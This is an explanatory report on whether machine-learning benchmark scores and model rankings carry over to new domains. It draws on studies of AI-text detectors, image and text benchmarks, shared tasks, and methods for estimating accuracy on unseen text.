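Smirnov argues that detectors can't stop flagging formal writing disproportionately without losing the ability to detect text from new models, and none of the remedies tried in the study fixed the bias while keeping that ability. The claim covers only new models and human text from other corpora. Four of six deployed detectors showed the bias when texts were matched for length, so it is common but not universal. A wider comparison found a strong trade-off between fairness to formal writers and detection of new models, but Smirnov left out 20 detectors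 that were weak on both, which makes the trade-off look stronger than it is.

### Eight domains at once

The strongest evidence that detectors can cope with varied text comes from a 2025 competition described in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The organisers tested 23 detectors from nine teams on scientific abstracts, books, news, poetry, recipes, Reddit posts, film and other reviews, and Wikipedia, with machine-written versions from 11 language models. The winning detector caught 99.4% of the machine-written text at a false-positive rate of 5%. Its lowest detection rate in any domain was 98.3%, on Reddit posts.

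These results suggest that a single detector can learn many kinds of text at once. A model that relied on a single feature of news articles would not have caught 99.3% of machine-written poetry. A company that knows where its text will come from can therefore collect training examples from each source.

However, all eight domains and all 11 language models were in the training data. The organisers chose this to find out whether one detector could handle a large but fixed set of sources. The test documents were new, but they came from the same distribution as the training documents, so 99.4% is an average of eight in-domain scores. Dugan and colleagues warn that detectors still generalise poorly to domains and language models they have not seen. One team entered detectors it had not trained on the competition's data, and the better of them caught 57.1%. Its design also differed, so the lack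 of training on that data isn't the only possible reason for the gap.

Controlling the false-positive rate also requires knowing the domain. The organisers set a separate threshold for each detector in each domain, using 200 human-written texts, so that the detector would wrongly flag about ten of them, or 5%. With so few texts, the true rate could easily be 2% or 8%. Text from a ninth domain would have no such threshold, and the formal essays in Smirnov's tests show that a threshold set on other writing can fail badly. Even a true rate of 5% is high for some uses. If 100 of 1,000 student essays were machine-written, a detector this good would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the other 900, so almost a third of the accused students would be innocent.

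Some of the success may also come from shortcuts. The organisers found that the machine-written recipes had numbered steps and the human ones did not. The winning detector caught 100% of the machine-written recipes. After Dugan and colleagues removed only the most obvious differences of this kind by hand and retrained a standard detector, its score fell from 92.7 to 89.7. Subtler differences may have remained, so this drop may understate how much the detectors relied on formatting.

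## Whether the best model on the benchmark is the best elsewhere

A shortcut can raise a model's benchmark score without making it better at the task, so it can put the wrong model at the top of a ranking. How often this happens is a separate question from how far scores fall on new text. A model that gets 90% on the benchmark could score much lower on new text and still be the best model there.

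Benchmark scores can rank models correctly for other kinds of text even when they overstate how well the models will do there. At CoNLL-2005, every role labeller scored at least 8 points lower on fiction, but the top four stayed in the same order. In the SQuAD replication, scores on the new test sets rose almost linearly with scores on the original, which implies that better models mostly stayed better. A company choosing a model needs only the ranking, but to plan for errors it needs to know how well the model will score on its own text.

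### Accuracy on the line

The best-known evidence that models keep their ranking on data from elsewhere comes from images. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out pictures from its training source and on pictures from elsewhere, then plotted one accuracy against the other. The table gives the $R^2$ of the fitted line, which is the share of the variation in out-of-domain accuracy that the line accounts for.

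| Training source | New test pictures | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures of the same classes from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | A rebuilt ImageNet test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs (pretrained models) | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
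| Wildlife photographs (models trained from scratch) | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it along the line relating benchmark scores to scores elsewhere, but not off it. The lines did not follow the diagonal, where the two scores are equal, so scores differed between the benchmark and other test sets even where the models' ranking stayed the same.

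Miller and colleagues drew these plots on the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy $a$, written $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, is the value below which a share $a$ of a standard normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The trends are straighter on this scale than in percentage points.

Suppose the line for some new domain has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.6:

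$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{out}}) = 0.9\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{in}}) - 0.6.$$

An in-domain accuracy of 90% has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.6 gives 0.55, which converts back to an accuracy of 71%.

| In-domain accuracy | Probit | Predicted probit | Predicted out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 56% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.55 | 71% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.88 | 81% |
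| 99% | 2.33 | 1.49 | 93% |

Every model loses accuracy on the new domain, but models that score higher on the benchmark also score higher there. A model with 95% accuracy on the benchmark scores about ten points higher on the new domain than a model with 90%.

Even when $R^2$ is very high, two models with similar scores may rank differently on the new domain. Suppose models scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 0.05 on the probit scale, which is about 1.4 points at an accuracy of 81%. If their in-domain accuracies are spread evenly on that scale between 60% and 95%, $R^2$ is about 0.98. On the new domain, a model with 95% in-domain accuracy will almost certainly beat one with 90%. But a model with 95.5% will beat one with 95.0% only about three times in four, and the top entries on leaderboards are often less than half a point apart.

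### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory in which each class is a round cloud of points in a space with $d$ dimensions. The clouds have centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a spread of $\sigma$. A linear classifier relies on one direction in this space, which we can write as a vector $\theta$ of length 1. In the new domain, the centres shrink by a factor $\alpha$ and move by $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$, also of length 1, while the spread grows by a factor $\gamma$. The classifier's two accuracies then satisfy

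$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{out}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{in}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,(\theta\cdot\Delta).$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second term depends on how closely the move lines up with the direction the classifier relies on. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so this term is close to zero and the models stay near the line.

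The argument fails if the change of domain specifically alters the features the classifier relies on. This happens when a model depends on a shortcut that is missing from the new domain. If models depend on the shortcut to different degrees, the last term differs between them and can change their ranking.

Miller and colleagues found several exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting breast cancer, models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new one. When random noise was added to CIFAR-10 pictures, the $R^2$ between accuracy on the original and noisy pictures was only 0.44. Pretraining also changed the line for the wildlife photographs, so a pretrained model and one trained from scratch could have the same benchmark score but different expected accuracy elsewhere.

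### When a higher score predicts a lower one

In the invented news corpus with datelines, a classifier that used only the named witnesses scored 80% on both the benchmark and the single newspaper, and one that used only the dateline scored 98.5% and 50%. Now suppose a classifier follows the dateline on a random share $\lambda$ of stories and the witnesses on the rest. Its accuracies in percent are

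$$A_{\text{in}} = 80 + 18.5\lambda, \qquad A_{\text{out}} = 80 - 30\lambda.$$

For each point gained on the benchmark, a model loses 1.6 points on the newspaper, and the model with the best benchmark score is the worst one for the newspaper.

Real models also differ in how well they use evidence that holds everywhere, and using it better raises scores both on the benchmark and elsewhere. Whether a plot of one score against the other slopes up or down therefore depends partly on which models it includes. It slopes up if the models differ mostly in general ability, and down if they are about equally able but rely on a shortcut to different degrees.

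In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten pretrained networks and retrained only the last layer of each on Camelyon17, for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy on familiar hospitals had lower accuracy on a new one. The differences in accuracy on familiar hospitals were small, so the researchers also trained sets of classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. These classifiers covered a wider range of scores and made the downward trend obvious. In some plots, accuracy on the new hospital first rose with accuracy on familiar hospitals, then fell.

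Common research practice can hide this pattern. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trends disappeared. The plot showed a vertical band of models with similar in-domain scores and very different scores on the new hospital. Saving only the version with the best in-domain score from each training run also hides the pattern, because it discards the versions that did better elsewhere.

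The researchers also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets using standard training methods. One of these was a text dataset of scientific papers from different periods. This is good evidence that inverse correlations occur on real data, but it doesn't show how common they are among competition entries. Many of the clearest cases compare versions of one network, whereas leaderboard entries usually differ in general ability as well.

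### Memorised label errors

Wrong labels in the training data can also cause models that score higher in-domain to score lower elsewhere. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a shortcut for the label. When they also corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained the models until they fitted every training label, models with higher in-domain accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on new images. With clean labels, the correlation was positive despite the shortcut. It was also positive, though weaker, for models that had not fitted all the wrong labels, such as those whose training stopped early.

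To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use details unrelated to the task. Relying on them may do little harm on familiar data, but it can cause many errors when the details change. In a simulation with a linear classifier and noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that a larger training set raised in-domain accuracy but lowered out-of-domain accuracy. Text corpora contain wrong labels too, but corrupting half the labels is extreme, and both real datasets in the study consisted of images.

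### Groups hidden in the average

Models that score higher on the benchmark can also score higher on a new test set as a whole but lower on some groups of examples within it. In this invented example, the new test set has equal numbers of comments from two groups.

| Model | Benchmark | Group 1 | Group 2 | Whole new test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 85 | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Newer | 90 | 92 | 64 | 78 |

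The newer model is better on the benchmark and on the new test set as a whole, but the older one is the better choice for someone whose comments resemble those in group 2.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups. For each dataset, they trained hundreds or thousands of models and recorded which new examples each one got right. They then used an algorithm to search for a large subset on which models with higher in-domain accuracy did worse. One dataset consisted of online comments labelled as toxic or not. They trained 710 models for it and found a subset of 25,000 comments, about half of the new test set, with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. For chest X-rays, the subset covered about three quarters of the test set.

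A search over so many possible subsets might find a negative correlation by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation on models they had not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive trend. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. However, the algorithm picks comments by how models perform on them, so developers cannot tell whether their own text is similar unless they can tell what those comments have in common.

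*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (an earlier 2025 paper by Salaudeen and other colleagues) argues that on many benchmarks, models with higher scores on the original test set also score higher on the new one because the new set leaves harmful shortcuts intact. ISOT's world news articles were a test of this kind, since every genuine article still came from Reuters.

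### Near and distant versions of ImageNet

How well benchmark accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere also depends on how much the new data differ from the benchmark. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) compared twelve models that had learned visual features without labels. They trained a final classifying layer for each model on ImageNet and tested it on variants of the ImageNet test set. Accuracy on ImageNet itself correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on two close variants, one with corrected labels and one with newly collected photographs. The correlation was about 0.6 on three distant variants, which contained artistic renditions, sketches and photographs chosen to mislead classifiers.

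| Model | ImageNet | New photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1 (1st) | 61.4 (1st) | 18.9 (7th) | 19.2 (8th) |
| SwAV | 75.0 (2nd) | 61.3 (2nd) | 18.7 (8th) | 19.3 (7th) |
| MoCo | 74.4 (3rd) | 61.1 (3rd) | 24.4 (1st) | 26.1 (1st) |
| BYOL | 73.1 (6th) | 59.7 (6th) | 20.6 (2nd) | 21.4 (3rd) |

The measured correlation is 0.6, but with only twelve models the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.9. Most of the correlation comes from the gap between the top seven models and the five weaker ones. Among the top seven, which were within 2.3 points of each other on ImageNet, the correlation between ImageNet scores and accuracy on renditions or sketches is close to zero. The benchmark was therefore useful for ruling out weak models but not for choosing among strong ones.

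### The 2019 sepsis contest

The 2019 PhysioNet challenge directly tested whether models keep their ranking on data from a source hidden from the teams. Teams had to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, about six hours before its onset. They used patient records containing vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details, not text. Teams could train on records from hospital systems A and B, and the organisers tested the final entries on hidden patients from A, B and a third system, C. *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) reports that 88 teams submitted entries that could be scored.

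The organisers ranked entries by a utility score, which rewarded early warnings and penalised late warnings, missed cases and false alarms. They also computed the AUROC, the chance that an entry gives a higher risk estimate to a random positive case than to a random negative one. The table shows how closely the rankings matched between hospital systems, with 1 meaning the same order and 0 meaning no relationship.

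| Hospital systems | Rank correlation, utility score | Rank correlation, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.949 | 0.973 |
| A and C | −0.033 | 0.938 |
| B and C | 0.013 | 0.947 |

By the contest's own measure, rankings on A and B did not predict rankings on C. Agreement between A and B did not help predict the rankings on C, because teams had training data from both A and B. Clifford (2020), one of the organisers, concludes in *The Future AI in Healthcare* that contests need data from at least three independent sources, at least one of them completely hidden from entrants.

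However, the AUROC rankings carried over almost perfectly. Programs that were better at sorting cases by risk in A and B were also better in C. The utility score also depends on how high the risk must be before the program raises an alarm. Teams had no data from C to set that cut-off, so badly placed cut-offs are a likely reason the utility rankings changed. If so, resetting the cut-offs with some labelled records from C might have restored much of the order, but the contest did not test this. Badly placed cut-offs can also affect text classifiers, as they did DistilBERT on new ISOT topics.

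### Rankings on text

Most of the large studies of whether models keep their ranking on other data use images, and there is less evidence from text. The SQuAD replication is still among the best text studies, but it covers a single task.

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested 21 language models on eight tasks and 15 out-of-domain datasets. Scores fell by 20% on average, but ELECTRA-large ranked first on both familiar text (89.2) and unfamiliar text (74.6). RoBERTa-large and T5-large, only 0.13 points apart on familiar text, swapped places on unfamiliar text. Scores on the two kinds of text had a linear relationship on most tasks, but the relationship was extremely weak for two paraphrase-recognition datasets, one drawn from news and the other from questions posted online. These models are now several generations old, so the study is more useful for understanding benchmarks than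 for choosing a current model.

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained seven models on a small sample of SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for similar tasks. OLMo2 32B scored highest on SNLI, at 98.0%, and on five of the other seven datasets. But on SciTail, which comes from science questions, it scored 60.7%, behind all four models from the older OPT family. The smallest OPT model, with less than a tenth as many parameters as OLMo2 32B, scored 74.1%.

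In their main analysis, Boglioni and colleagues tested whether a model that did better than expected on one new dataset also did so on others. They scored each model repeatedly during training and estimated its expected score on each new dataset from its in-domain score at that point. Sometimes a model that did better than expected on one dataset also did so on another, and sometimes it did worse than expected there. The pattern varied from model to model. The models were trained on at most 128 examples, so the results may not hold for fully trained systems, but they are a reason not to treat one out-of-domain test as a measure of general robustness.

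Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that among methods designed to stop models learning shortcuts, the best on one benchmark did poorly on another. They therefore recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the intended use.

### When to trust the order

Choosing the model with the best benchmark score is reasonable when it leads by several points and the new text resembles the benchmark text. The choice is safer if the candidates had similar pretraining, the training labels are mostly right and no obvious mark of a text's source reveals its label. It is much less reliable when the lead is half a point, the new text is of a very different kind or the system's usefulness depends on a threshold set on the old data.

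To choose a model for a particular use, a developer can test the top few candidates on a labelled random sample of the text the system will handle. It is worth including a model with a slightly lower benchmark score and different training, or an earlier version of the leader, in case the benchmark has favoured models that rely on a shortcut. Every candidate should classify the same items, at the threshold it would use in deployment.

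The comparison between two models then depends only on the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that out of $n$ items, model A alone is right on $b$ and model B alone is right on $c$. A's lead is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 items, $b = 90$ and $c = 60$, A leads by 3 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points, so A is probably better on this text. With 300 items and the same proportions, the margin is about 4.4 points, so it is unclear which model is better. The developer could label more text, or choose the cheaper model if a difference of a few points doesn't matter. If the text includes distinct groups, such as complaints and routine enquiries, the developer should also compare the models within each group, which takes a larger sample.

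## Measuring transfer with labelled text from other domains

Developers often have to estimate how well a system will do on a new kind of text before they have any labels for it. If they have labelled text from several other domains, they can treat one of those as the new domain and measure the drop in performance directly.

### Leave-one-domain-out

1. Developers collect labelled text from several domains, such as news, reviews, emails and forum posts.
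2. They set one domain aside and train a model on all the others.
3. They test the model on the domain they set aside.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until every domain has had a turn as the test set.
5. They report each score and the mean, then train the final model on all the domains.

In this invented example, the last column comes from an ordinary random split, in which the model trains on text from all four domains.

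| Test domain | Accuracy, domain left out of training | Accuracy, random split |
|---|---|---|
| News | 86 | 92 |
| Reviews | 80 | 90 |
| Emails | 78 | 88 |
| Forum posts | 68 | 86 |
| Mean | 78 | 89 |

The best estimate for a fifth domain is 78%, not 89%, but it is rough because the four scores have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. If the four domains were drawn at random from a population with normally distributed scores, the 95% range for the next one would run from about 51% to 100%. Adding more domains would narrow that range, but labelling more text from the same four would hardly help.

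The method assumes that the training and test domains are all drawn at random from one distribution over domains, which *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) calls a "meta-distribution". This assumption is important because, in practice, developers use whichever labelled collections exist. Four collections of edited prose, for example, give little idea of how a model will do on text messages.

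Developers also have to keep whole sources out of the training data, because texts from the same source have a lot in common. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) gives an extreme case, a model that identifies the type of script in images of manuscripts. It was right on 97% of pages when other pages of the same manuscripts were in its training data, and on 54% when they were not. On the official test set, which also consists of unseen manuscripts, it scored 39%.

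Developers with only one corpus can split it so that the test examples differ as much as possible from the training examples. *Splytters* (2026), a software library for making such splits, includes a demonstration on artificial data in which one classifier scored 98% on a random split and 59% to 91% on five deliberately difficult ones. Such splits are useful for finding weaknesses, but the scores vary too widely to predict accuracy on a particular new domain.

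### How accurate the estimates are

Researchers can test leave-one-domain-out by hiding one more domain and comparing the forecast with the actual score on it. Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, using 103,438 heart recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They hid one source and used the other four to forecast the AUROC on it, both with random splits and by leaving out one source at a time. Then they trained on all four, tested on the hidden source and compared the result with the forecasts.

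Across four kinds of model, the forecasts from random splits were on average 4 to 11 points too high. The leave-one-source-out forecasts ranged from 3 points too low to 0.4 points too high on average. We should expect these forecasts to be slightly low, since each model behind them trains on three sources and the final model trains on four.

However, removing the bias did not always make individual forecasts much more accurate. For one neural network, the root-mean-square error fell only from 15.9 points to 13.7, because the forecasts were still far too high for some hospitals and far too low for others. These error figures are uncertain because they come from only five sources.

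Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, applied the method to 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine corpora in seven languages. They trained small models, called probes, to predict each writer's level from the internal activations of a language model. Average agreement with the human ratings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.587 on a random split and 0.379 on corpora left out of training. The probes beat a simple baseline, which used only the lengths of essays, sentences and words, by 0.141 on the random split and by 0.043 on the left-out corpora.

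Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned properties of each corpus, such as its topics and language, instead of a general measure of proficiency. The probes lost most of their lead over the baseline, which supports this conclusion. The fall in the agreement score is harder to interpret. Agreement scores of this kind tend to be lower over a narrow range of levels, even if the errors are no larger, and a single corpus often covers fewer levels than the full collection. The Italian corpus, for example, has only two essays above the lower intermediate level.

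### Keeping the held-out domain out of the tuning

A model's score on the held-out domain is no longer a fair estimate if developers used it to choose settings, such as how long to train the model, because that domain has then influenced the model. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests on seven collections of images, choosing among 20 settings by the score on the held-out domain raised the average accuracy of ordinary training from 67.0% to 68.9%.

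The effect is much larger than average on one collection, in which the relationship between a digit's colour and its label changes from one domain to the next. There, a training method designed to ignore such unstable features scored 51.8% when its settings were chosen without using the test domain, and 70.2% when they were chosen on it. A paper that reported only the second figure would overstate the method's performance on a new domain by 18.4 percentage points.

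Developers can avoid this by choosing settings using only the training domains. They can hold back a random sample from each, or run a second round of leave-one-domain-out among them. The second approach resembles the real task more closely, but in these experiments it led to worse choices (63.8% against 67.0% for ordinary training), mostly because of the collection of coloured digits.

### MultiNLI and the 2019 question-answering contest

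Benchmark builders can also choose one set of unseen domains for everyone to use. CoNLL-2005 had one unseen source and the 2019 sepsis contest had one hidden hospital system, but some benchmarks include several unseen domains.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence in each pair comes from one of ten genres, but only five genres are in the training data. The test data has a "matched" section with those five and a "mismatched" section with the other five, which include letters, face-to-face conversations and the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001.

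The best of the three models Williams and colleagues tried scored 72.3% on the matched section and 72.1% on the mismatched one. On SNLI, an older dataset based on image captions, the same model scored 60.7%, compared with 86.7% when trained on SNLI. The target drop on captions was therefore 26 points, although the model's score had barely fallen on the mismatched section.

The mismatched genres were probably too similar to the training genres to reveal the problem. For example, a simple model trained only on telephone calls, one of the training genres, scored nearly a point higher on face-to-face conversations, a mismatched genre, than on telephone calls. The same pool of annotators wrote the second sentence of every pair, so only the first sentence came from an unfamiliar genre. Williams and colleagues expected larger gaps to appear once models fitted the training genres more closely.

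*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest with more varied test data. Ten teams trained question-answering systems on six datasets, and the organisers tested the systems on 12 others, including biomedical abstracts, school exams, film plots and lecture transcripts. The teams had sample questions from six of the 12 and did not know what the other six were.

| System | F1 on the six training datasets | Mean F1 on the 12 others | Lowest | Highest |
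|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner (D-Net) | 84.1 | 72.5 | 53.5 (school exams) | 89.0 (questions made from templates) |
| Organisers' baseline (BERT-Large) | 76.3 | 61.8 | 41.4 (school exams) | 84.7 (questions made from templates) |

The winner's average loss of 11.6 points would have been a poor forecast of its loss on most individual datasets. The datasets also differed in difficulty. The winner scored higher on the six completely hidden datasets (76.1) than on the six it had samples from (68.9), which is hard to explain unless the hidden ones were easier.

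### Eight unusual text types

*GENTLE* contains text chosen to be unlike anything in existing English training data. It tests systems trained on GUM, a corpus that already covers 12 genres, from academic articles to video blogs. The parsing scores in the table are the share of words that the parser attaches to the right word with the right label. Coreference means working out which expressions refer to the same thing.

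| Task | GUM | GENTLE | Worst text type | Best text type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 97.5 | 88.3 | 75.2 (syllabuses) | 95.9 (esports commentary) |
| Parsing | 87.2 | 72.4 | 59.9 (syllabuses) | 82.8 (threat letters) |
| Finding entities (F1) | 76.9 | 72.7 | 63.9 (legal documents) | 82.7 (mathematical proofs) |
| Coreference (F1) | 66.1 | 34.7 | 9.7 (dictionary entries) | 49.4 (threat letters) |

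Training on a dozen genres did not prepare these systems for every other genre. Which genres were hardest also depended on the task. Proofs were among the hardest texts to parse, but the entity finder did better on them than on GUM, because mathematical variables are easy to spot.

A second person annotated about a tenth of the corpus, which helps to distinguish text that is hard to parse from text that is unfamiliar to the parser. On the excerpts from proofs, the second annotator agreed with the final parse on 84% of words, while the parser did so on 51%, so the parser had not learned a task that people could do. On dictionary entries the figures were 73% and 59%, so the text was hard for people too. On poetry both were about 88%. Each excerpt has only 200 to 250 words and punctuation marks, so these figures are uncertain by about five points.

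Each genre in GENTLE consists of two to five documents from one source, so a model's score on them may not hold for the genre as a whole. For instance, the poetry section mentions animals unusually often because it includes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

### AraGenre 2026

Current systems still struggle with unseen genres. *AraGenre 2026* (El-Haj, Ezzini and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which systems had to assign Arabic texts to one of six broad genres, such as legal or religious, and to a specific one, such as Sudanese song lyrics. Teams received 140 training examples and 110 development examples, most of them synthetic and tidy. The final test had 27,972 real texts in formal Arabic, Classical Arabic and several dialects, and used 74 specific genres for which the teams had definitions but no examples.

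The official score is the average of two macro-F1 scores, one for broad genres and one for specific genres. For the 13 teams that El-Haj and colleagues could match across both stages, the mean official score fell from 0.93 on the development examples to 0.53 on the final test. Across all 17 teams, the mean macro-F1 on the final test was 0.65 for broad genres and 0.32 for specific ones.

Much of the fall comes from the labels rather than the texts, because choosing among 74 specific genres is harder than choosing among six. The broad genres are a fairer comparison because the same six labels applied throughout. A combined development score of 0.93 requires a broad score of at least 0.87, even if every specific label was right. The 13 highest broad scores on the final test average 0.71, so the matched teams lost at least 0.16 on average with the labels unchanged. Part of that loss is probably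 luck, because the development figure is each team's best result on only 110 examples. The top three teams still reached about 0.90 on broad genres in the final test, so the best systems could handle the shift.

### Pooled scores, means and worst domains

Test sets with several domains need a rule for combining the scores. Suppose domain $d$ has $n_d$ of the $n$ test items and a model's accuracy on it is $A_d$. With $D$ domains, the pooled score and the mean over domains are

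$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d} n_d A_d, \qquad A_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} A_d.$$

In this invented case, the test set has 1,600 news items, 200 emails and 200 forum posts.

| Model | News | Emails | Forum posts | Pooled | Mean over domains | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 70 | 60 | **86.6** | 74.0 | 60 |
| B | 86 | 85 | 66 | 83.9 | **79.0** | 66 |
| C | 80 | 76 | 74 | 79.0 | 76.7 | **74** |

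Each model ranks first on one measure. Model A ranks first on the pooled score because 80% of the items are news, even though it scores lowest on both emails and forum posts.

David, Ogidi and colleagues (2021) analysed a Kaggle contest on finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields in *Global Wheat Challenge 2020*. The organisers wanted a method that would work anywhere, so they trained on European and North American photographs and tested on Asian and Australian ones. But roughly three quarters of the test photographs came from one Japanese collection, and every photograph had equal weight, so the score mostly measured performance on that collection.

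David and colleagues later rescored a sample of the entries using the mean over domains. The runner-up would have come first, the ninth-placed entry second and the winner third, while the third-placed entry would have fallen below 100th. They used corrected labels and their own version of the scoring program, so not all of the change in ranking is due to the averaging. They also found that the runner-up beat an older baseline on only 16 of 27 new sets of photographs. They recommend at least 10 to 15 test domains.

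A pooled score is the right choice if the test set has the same mix of text as the system will handle. If the developer knows the mix but the test set doesn't match it, they should weight each domain's accuracy by its expected share of traffic. The mean over domains suits a benchmark whose uses aren't known in advance, but it gives a domain with 20 items as much influence as one with 1,000. GENTLE avoids this problem by including about the same amount of each text type, and the pooled score and mean for its parser differ by only 0.3 points.

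The score on the worst domain matters most when a failure for one group of users is unacceptable, but it is also the measure most affected by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of ten domains, and each domain has 100 test items, its lowest score will be about 74% on average.

### How many target texts to label

Once developers have some text from the target domain, a labelled sample of it is more informative than any number of other domains. The usual formula for a confidence interval shows how large the sample should be. If the true accuracy is about 70%, the 95% margins are:

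| Labelled items | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points |
| 400 | ±4.5 points |
| 900 | ±3.0 points |
| 1,600 | ±2.2 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. A hundred items are enough to show that a system with a benchmark score of 90% is right only 70% of the time on the new text, which is often the most important thing to find out. The formula is unreliable near 100%, and it gives a margin of zero for a perfect score. A system that gets all 100 items right could still have an error rate of up to about 3%.

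These margins apply only to a random sample of the text the system will process. Developers should draw items at random from the logs, over a period long enough to include quiet and busy days. Messages that users complained about, or that were easy to export, would give a misleading score. Annotators should label the items without seeing the system's answers, which might influence their labels.

The margins of error are wider if many items come from the same document or conversation. If developers label 20 sentences from each of 20 documents, and the correlation between errors in the same document is 0.1, the 400 sentences give only about as much precision as 138 independent ones. The margin is then ±7.6 points instead of ±4.5. Labelling one or two sentences from each of several hundred documents would avoid most of this loss of precision.

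### Sampling for rare classes

A random sample may contain few examples of a rare class. If 2% of messages are complaints, 400 random messages will include about eight. Developers can get more examples by stratifying, which means dividing the messages into groups and sampling each group separately.

Suppose a system flags 500 of 10,000 messages as complaints, and annotators label 200 flagged messages and 200 unflagged ones. They find 120 complaints among the flagged messages, so precision is about 60% and the system has caught about 300 complaints. They find two complaints among the unflagged messages, a rate of 1%, so the system has missed about 95 complaints in the 9,500 messages it didn't flag. Recall is therefore about $300/395$, or 76%.

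The developers have to scale each group back up to its real size. Counting right answers in the sample would give an accuracy of 79.5%, but the weighted figure is 97%. The estimate of recall is also very uncertain because it depends on two messages. The true rate of missed complaints could easily be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6%, so recall could be as low as 47% or as high as 96%. Labelling more of the messages that the system almost flagged, as a separate group, would usually narrow this range fastest.

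### Using new labels to test or to train

Developers could also train on the new labels instead of testing on them. *A Cross-Genre Ensemble Approach to Robust Reddit Part of Speech Tagging* (Behzad and Zeldes, 2020) compares small and large training sets for tagging Reddit posts. All the training sets in the table come from the web except OntoNotes, which is mostly edited print and transcribed speech.

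| Training text | Words and punctuation marks | Accuracy on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5,727 | 93.5 |
| Six other GUM genres, each by itself | 11,868 to 16,920 | 91.8 to 93.3 |
| GUM interviews | 18,037 | 94.2 |
| Seven GUM genres together, without Reddit | 101,277 | 95.7 |
| The same seven plus Reddit | 107,004 | 95.9 |
| English Web Treebank | 204,609 | 94.8 |
| OntoNotes | 2,442,000 | 93.7 |

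Behzad and Zeldes write in their abstract that a little Reddit text can outperform ten times as much from other web genres. Their scores do not support that ratio. Training on the Reddit text gave better scores than training on six single genres two to three times its size, but worse scores than both web collections more than ten times its size. The test set has 2,966 words and punctuation marks, which gives each score a margin of error of almost a point, so several of these differences could be chance. A more cautious conclusion is that Reddit text was more useful per word, and that a large and varied collection from elsewhere made up for its absence. Adding the Reddit text to the seven other genres raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, or about five words.

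Fisch and colleagues also found that a better model could improve scores more than a few labelled examples from the target domain. They trained their baseline further on 674 to 2,948 questions from each of six target datasets, which raised its average F1 by 4.6 points. The winning system, without that extra training, still scored higher on five of the six. For Yoruba radio, however, Falola and colleagues got a large gain from training data that included only 200 sentences from the target domain.

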